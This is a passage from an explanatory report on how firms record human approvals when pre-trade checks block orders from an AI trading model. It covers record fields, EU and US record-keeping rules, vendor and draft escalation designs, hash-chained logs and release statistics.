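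Emergency access deliberately suspends part of the separation. An engineer restarting a failed pre-trade check at night may need powers that nobody should have during the day, including the ability to switch the check off. Syed and colleagues warn that an emergency pause must not become an unrestricted way to transfer funds. The fund's emergency account should be able to stop the model and cancel its outstanding orders, but not send new purchases or raise limits. While the check is down, the gateway should not accept orders that need it.

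An emergency route for hedges needs separate credentials and a maximum size. Using it should immediately alert someone outside the trading desk, since several more trades may happen before a review the next morning.

These permissions also need an end date that software enforces. Otherwise, a deputy's account could remain in place too long, as Citigroup's emergency threshold did. Access for a one-week holiday should expire when the week ends. If the risk officer returns a day late, someone with the power to appoint deputies can renew it for that day.

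## What the record of an escalation must contain

An escalation record stores what the check blocked, who responded, what they saw and what happened next. If a client asks in 2029 why the example fund tried to exceed its 5% limit three years earlier, the answer will have to come from this record, because the risk officer who approved the purchase may have left and developers will have replaced the model several times.

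A record can easily show that somebody approved an order, but people disagree about whether it can also show that the approver made a real decision. Vendors of approval software say it can, if the system stores everything the approver knew. A sceptic would reply that the record could be the same whether the approver read all of that information or none of it.

### A record of one blocked purchase

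The table follows the €6m purchase from the block to the re-check that rejected it at 6.17%. The times, version numbers and approver's reason are illustrative.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact order | What did the first channel want to do? | Buy 120,000 shares at about €50; hash of the order |
| Limit and version | Which rule blocked it, and who set that rule? | 5% per issuer, the firm's own limit, version 14 |
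| Measured breach | How far over the limit would the fund have gone? | €24.00m of €400.00m, or 6.00%; €4.00m over |
| Model version and inputs | What produced the proposal, and from what data? | Model 8.3; saved copies of the 10:01 prices and 09:55 position file |
| Proposer | Who is responsible for the request? | Model 8.3, supervised by the portfolio manager |
| Approver and authority | Who decided, and what entitled them to? | Risk officer, under version 6 of the release policy |
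| What the approver saw | What did they know when they decided? | Order, custodian's holding of €18.00m and resulting 6.00%; model's reasons only after a provisional decision |
| Reason | Why was this case exceptional? | A large shareholder is selling today only; the fund could sell the excess within a day |
| Conditions | What exactly did they allow? | This order only, up to 6.0% of the fund, until 10:18 |
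| Times | Was there time to think, and was the answer still current? | Blocked 10:02, sent 10:03, opened 10:05, approved 10:12, re-checked 10:16 |
| Re-check result | Did the facts still fit the approval? | No: at €51.50 the holding would be €24.72m of €400.54m, or 6.17% |
| Final trade | What happened in the market? | Nothing; the fund still holds 360,000 shares |

The fund bought nothing, so its trading records would not show the episode. A file of approvals alone would be misleading, because it would show permission to hold 6.0% but no purchase.

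The record must include its own copies of the evidence, because anyone who follows a link to "the position file" in 2029 will see the file as it is then, not as it was at 09:55. In their wealth-management simulation, Kurz and colleagues tied each approval to a matching calculation and one version of the evidence, and their test cases included a correction that arrived after approval. They also simulated the approvals, so their results are better evidence about the software's rules than about human approvers.

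It is hard to establish what the approver saw. Most systems can save the data they send to a screen, but the screen may show something else. At Bybit, the altered interface displayed one transaction and collected signatures for another, so a log of the signed transaction would have wrongly suggested that the signers had seen it. A fund can reduce this risk by having the second channel's display record what it showed and when the approver opened each part.

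### What the law requires

Designers, not lawmakers, propose most of these fields. The main record-keeping rules for EU investment firms are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016). A firm must immediately record every client order and every initial decision to deal. An annex lists the details to record, including the trader and algorithm responsible for the decision, the security, the quantity, the price and the exact time. Firms must also record later changes, cancellations, execution and other such events in sequence. The annex has no entry for the limit, the size of a breach, the person who released the order or their reason.

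A broader duty partly fills this gap, because regulators must be able to reconstruct each key stage in the processing of a transaction. A release is surely a key stage if the order couldn't have gone out without it, but this argument works only for orders that ended in a trade. Firms must also keep their procedures in writing, including the one for releases under Article 15(6), and record relevant calls and messages. A portfolio manager's call to press the risk officer for a release may count as a relevant internal conversation.

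RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), requires a firm to be able to determine who made each material change to its trading software, who approved it, when it happened and what it was. RTS 6 has no equally explicit duty to record who released a blocked order, even though a designated individual must authorise the release. Brokers that give clients direct access to an exchange must record the clients' orders, the alerts from their own monitoring and any changes to their filters, so if a broker's check stops a fund's order, the broker may have better evidence of the block than the fund does.

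*Administrative Procedures and Control Mechanism*, a chapter of the EU directive on UCITS managers, requires fund managers to keep enough information on each portfolio transaction to reconstruct the order and the trade. If an order was revoked, the record must include the reasons. Risk staff must also regularly report actual or foreseeable breaches of a fund's limits to senior management. Better Regulation's *Article 64 Recording of portfolio transactions* sets a similar recording duty for managers of alternative funds, and its *Article 66 Recordkeeping requirements* sets a retention period of at least five years.

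In the United States, SEC Rule 204-2 (*Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers* in the Code of Federal Regulations) requires registered investment advisers to write a memorandum of each order they give and of any change or cancellation. The memorandum must name the person who recommended the transaction and the person who placed the order, but it doesn't have to name anyone who approved an exception. Advisers must also keep every version of their compliance policies in effect during the past five years, which would include a written release procedure.

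| Who keeps the record | What it must cover | Does it cover an order refused inside the firm? | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU investment firm | Every initial decision to deal | Probably, if the model had authority to decide | Five years |
| EU high-frequency trading firm, additional rule | Every submitted order | No | Five years from submission |
| UCITS manager | Every portfolio transaction | Not clearly | Five years |
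| EU alternative fund manager | Every portfolio transaction | Not clearly | Five years |
| US registered adviser | Every order given, changed or cancelled | Not clearly | Five years from the end of the fiscal year of the last entry, the first two in the adviser's office |

The American period can be longer. If an adviser's fiscal year ends in December and it makes the last entry on an order in March 2026, it must keep the memorandum until the end of 2031. EU regulators can ask investment firms to keep recorded communications for seven years instead of five, and can also require fund managers to keep transaction records for longer.

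### Refused and abandoned orders

Whether a firm must record a refused order depends partly on how much authority its model has. If the example fund's model can trade without asking anyone, it has arguably made a decision to deal before the check blocks the order. An investment firm using such a model should record that decision even if the order is later refused or expires. If the model only makes recommendations, a rejected recommendation is harder to describe as a decision to deal.

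The fund rules are less helpful because they apply to transactions. It isn't clear that an order that never left the firm is a portfolio transaction, or that stopping it is a revocation. Similarly, an American adviser could argue that it never "gave" an order that its own software blocked.

Lawmakers have been stricter about employees' personal trades. A UCITS manager must record any authorisation or prohibition of such a trade, and an American adviser must record its reasons for approving certain purchases by staff with access to sensitive trading information. Neither set of rules requires an equivalent record when a fund exceeds its own limit, even though far more of the clients' money may be at stake.

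A fund should keep records of refused and expired requests for as long as it keeps records of released ones, even if the law doesn't require it. Without them, nobody can calculate how often approvers say yes, or notice that the model generated the same purchase request nine times before someone approved it.

### KYE Protocol's approval brief

KYE Protocol's *No blind approvals for AI-agent actions* describes a vendor's design for recording what an approver knew. Before deciding, the approver receives a signed "approval brief" with 13 items. The brief identifies the actor, its type (such as an AI agent or a service), the principal it acts for, and the chain of authority behind it. It describes the proposed action, its scope, and the current state of the parties and resources involved. It also gives a risk level, a recommended decision, recommended controls, and a map of intended and possible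 unintended consequences. Finally, it includes a snapshot of the facts shown to the approver and the period for which the brief is valid.

The snapshot is the most useful part of the record. It stores the facts, their sources and any questions the approver asked. If the risk officer asked whether the €18m included that morning's trades, that is good evidence that they were thinking about the order, because somebody clicking through a queue would be unlikely to ask.

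The software that writes the brief only assembles what other systems supply. KYE Protocol presents this as an advantage because the software adds no assessment of its own, but any wrong holding in the position file will also reach the approver uncorrected. The brief also includes a recommended decision, and an approver who reads "allow" before looking at the figures is primed to agree. The record should therefore show whether the approver saw the recommendation before or after making a provisional decision.

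The system seals the brief, the snapshot and the decision into a signed file that an auditor can verify offline. It seals the file before the decision goes back to the software that enforces it, so the file can't include the re-check or the trade. For the €6m purchase, the file would end with an approval at 6.0%, and the fund would need to add a linked entry for the later refusal at 6.17%.

KYE Protocol's sample brief is a request for a bank's chief risk officer to raise a payment agent's limit from $10,000 to $50,000 per transaction, rather than to approve a release. It has separate entries for only five of the 13 items, though the documents it refers to may contain the rest.

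### Sato's escalation request and rationale record

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a more detailed format. Like Schrock's document, it is an individual internet draft, not a standard. The September 2026 version expires in March 2027.

In Sato's design, a controlling program outside the AI agent pauses the agent's work and sends a person an escalation request. The request identifies the agent's session and its authorisation, and explains what triggered the pause. If the trigger was a threshold, the request names the threshold and the condition that was met. For the example fund, these would be the 5% limit and the 6.00% holding. The other main contents are the agent's goal, its stated confidence, the action it wants to take, what it could do if the person agrees, and an ordered list of approvers, each with a deadline. Nobody who delivers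 the request may edit or summarise it, so an approver's AI assistant couldn't replace it with a shorter version.

The controlling program signs the request and the approver signs the decision. The approver's signature covers only the request number, the approver's identity, the decision and the time, whereas in Schrock's design it covers the order itself. An auditor therefore has to verify both signatures and confirm that the request describes the order in question. If the fund lost the request, the remaining signature would show that the risk officer had approved request 4127, but not which order it described.

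A separate decision rationale record holds the person's reason. It contains a category, an explanation in the person's own words, a safety basis where one is needed, and an optional reference such as an incident number. Nobody can change the record once it is stored. The draft requires a reason for terminating an agent's session and recommends one for an approval with conditions. A reason is generally optional for a plain approval, but approvals in the most sensitive class of high-stakes actions require one. A fund should require a reason every time someone releases a blocked order, since releasing an order is usually riskier than leaving it blocked.

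The possible answers also do not fully suit a fund. An approver can agree, agree with conditions, choose a different action, end the session, ask for more time or, in some cases, pay for more computing resources. The approver can give a plain "no" only to two kinds of request, both made before an action. For other requests, a risk officer who only wants to refuse the €6m purchase would have to choose a different action or end the model's session.

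Sato's event log is more thorough. It records each notification, whether it arrived, each missed deadline and any attempt to answer a request that is already closed. An investigator could distinguish an approver who ignored a request from one who never received it. The draft also lets software approve some requests when the deadline passes, though not high-value ones. The log records when this happens, so readers should be able to distinguish these approvals from a person's.

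### Signs that the approver made a decision

Sato also tries to measure whether approvers are paying attention. Before accepting an approval, the controlling program calculates a readiness score between 0 and 1. By default, 25% of the score depends on how fast the person answers, 20% on whether their decisions vary, 20% on how often they give a reason when the draft recommends one, 20% on the length of the session and 15% on signs of emotional strain. A score below 0.40, combined with other warning signs, forces the approver to take a break.

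Suppose a rested approver answers every request in two seconds, has approved the last ten and never gives a reason. They get zero for speed, variety and reasons and full marks for the other two components, for a total score of 0.35. If the same approver pastes "reviewed and acceptable" into every reason box, the score rises to 0.55. This avoids both the break and the milder warning, which applies only below 0.55. The software checks that a reason is present, but the draft's rules forbid it from judging the reason's quality.

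Response time is better evidence of a careless approval than of a careful one. Nobody can compare an order with a custodian's file in two seconds, but an approver who takes seven minutes may have been doing something else. A specific question, an independent calculation of the holding or a condition suited to the order is stronger evidence of a careful review. In the example, the risk officer's 6.0% ceiling later stopped the purchase, but the officer might have copied that figure from the request.

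A record can show that some approvals were not real decisions and make it more believable that others were, but it can't prove what the approver was thinking. Sato leaves the difference between genuine and nominal oversight to a later document. Planted orders test an approver's general attentiveness better than a record does, but they can't show whether the approver was attentive at 10:12 on a particular morning.

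### Making changes to the record visible

EU rules require investment firms to keep records in which anyone inspecting them can see every correction and the contents before it, and which nobody can otherwise alter. These rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so firms can choose how to comply. American advisers must reasonably safeguard electronic records against loss, alteration and destruction, and store a duplicate separately.

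One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, the entry's hash is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose entry 1 records the block, entry 2 the approval up to 6.0% and entry 3 the refusal at 6.17%. If someone later changes the ceiling in entry 2 to 6.5%, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 3, so anyone who recalculates the chain can detect the change.

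A person who controls the whole log can change an entry and hide it by recalculating every later hash. To make such changes detectable, the firm regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the one the outsider holds. If the firm sends a hash only at six each evening, someone could still rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon. An outsider who holds only the hash can detect a change but can't restore the original, so it is better to send the outsider a full copy of the log.

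An alternative fund's depositary, the outside institution that safeguards its assets and oversees its manager, is a natural candidate to hold the escalation log. Under EU rules published on EUR-Lex, the manager must send the depositary all instructions about the fund's assets. The depositary also monitors the investment restrictions in the fund's offering documents and must have an escalation procedure for breaches. But a refused order may never become an instruction, and the firm's own 5% limit may not appear in the offering documents, so the firm would probably need a separate agreement for the depositary to hold the log.

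A hash chain can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with the records of brokers and exchanges, which should expose a missing trade but not a missing refusal. To find missing refusals, the firm can compare the pre-trade check's log with the release system's. If the check held 41 orders and the release system received 40 requests, one request is missing.

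The chain also preserves false information. If the position file gave the holding as €18m when the fund held €20m, the log proves only that nobody has changed the figure since. An auditor has to compare the figure with the custodian's records to find the mistake.

### Totals worth tracking

Some problems become visible only across many requests. ESMA expects firms to have performance indicators for their pre-trade checks to help them spot risky practices and unsuitable limits, but it doesn't specify indicators for releases. Suppose the example fund's check holds 40 orders in a quarter and sends them all to the second channel.

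| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Approver refused | 22 |
| Request expired unanswered | 6 |
| Approver agreed, but the re-check rejected the order | 3 |
| Approver agreed and the order went out | 9 |

The release rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%, if the firm counts every request, and 35% if it counts only answered requests. Either figure is reasonable as long as the firm uses the same one each quarter. A rise to 70% could mean the limit has become too tight or the approvers have stopped reading the requests, and the results of planted orders may show which.

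The record should separate the wait before the approver opens a request from the time they then spend reviewing it. A long wait suggests too few approvers, while a very short review suggests carelessness. Averaging only the 34 answered requests would make the channel look faster than it was, because another six expired before anyone answered. The firm should report expired requests separately, by hour and by approver. If all six fell on Friday afternoons, the firm needs better cover then. It should also record how many of the expired requests would have reduced the fund's risk, since those are the most harmful to lose.

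Repeated breaches of one limit usually point to a problem earlier in the process. If 25 of the 40 requests concern the 5% issuer limit, the model may not be treating it as a constraint, or the limit may need a review. The firm should group requests by company and direction as well as by exact order, because an order for 120,000 shares and a later one for 119,000 have different hashes but are effectively the same request.

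Later outcomes are easy to misread. Suppose the shares the fund buys after a release beat the market by 1% on average over the next month, and individual results typically vary by 8 percentage points around that average. The firm would need about 256 independent releases to confidently distinguish that gain from luck. At nine completed purchases a quarter, that would take about seven years, which is longer than the minimum retention period in any of these rules.

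The firm can learn more quickly by checking the facts behind each release, such as whether the holding was correct, whether the large shareholder stopped selling that day, and how long the fund took to get back under its limit. A trade approved using a wrong position file should count as a failure even if it was profitable.
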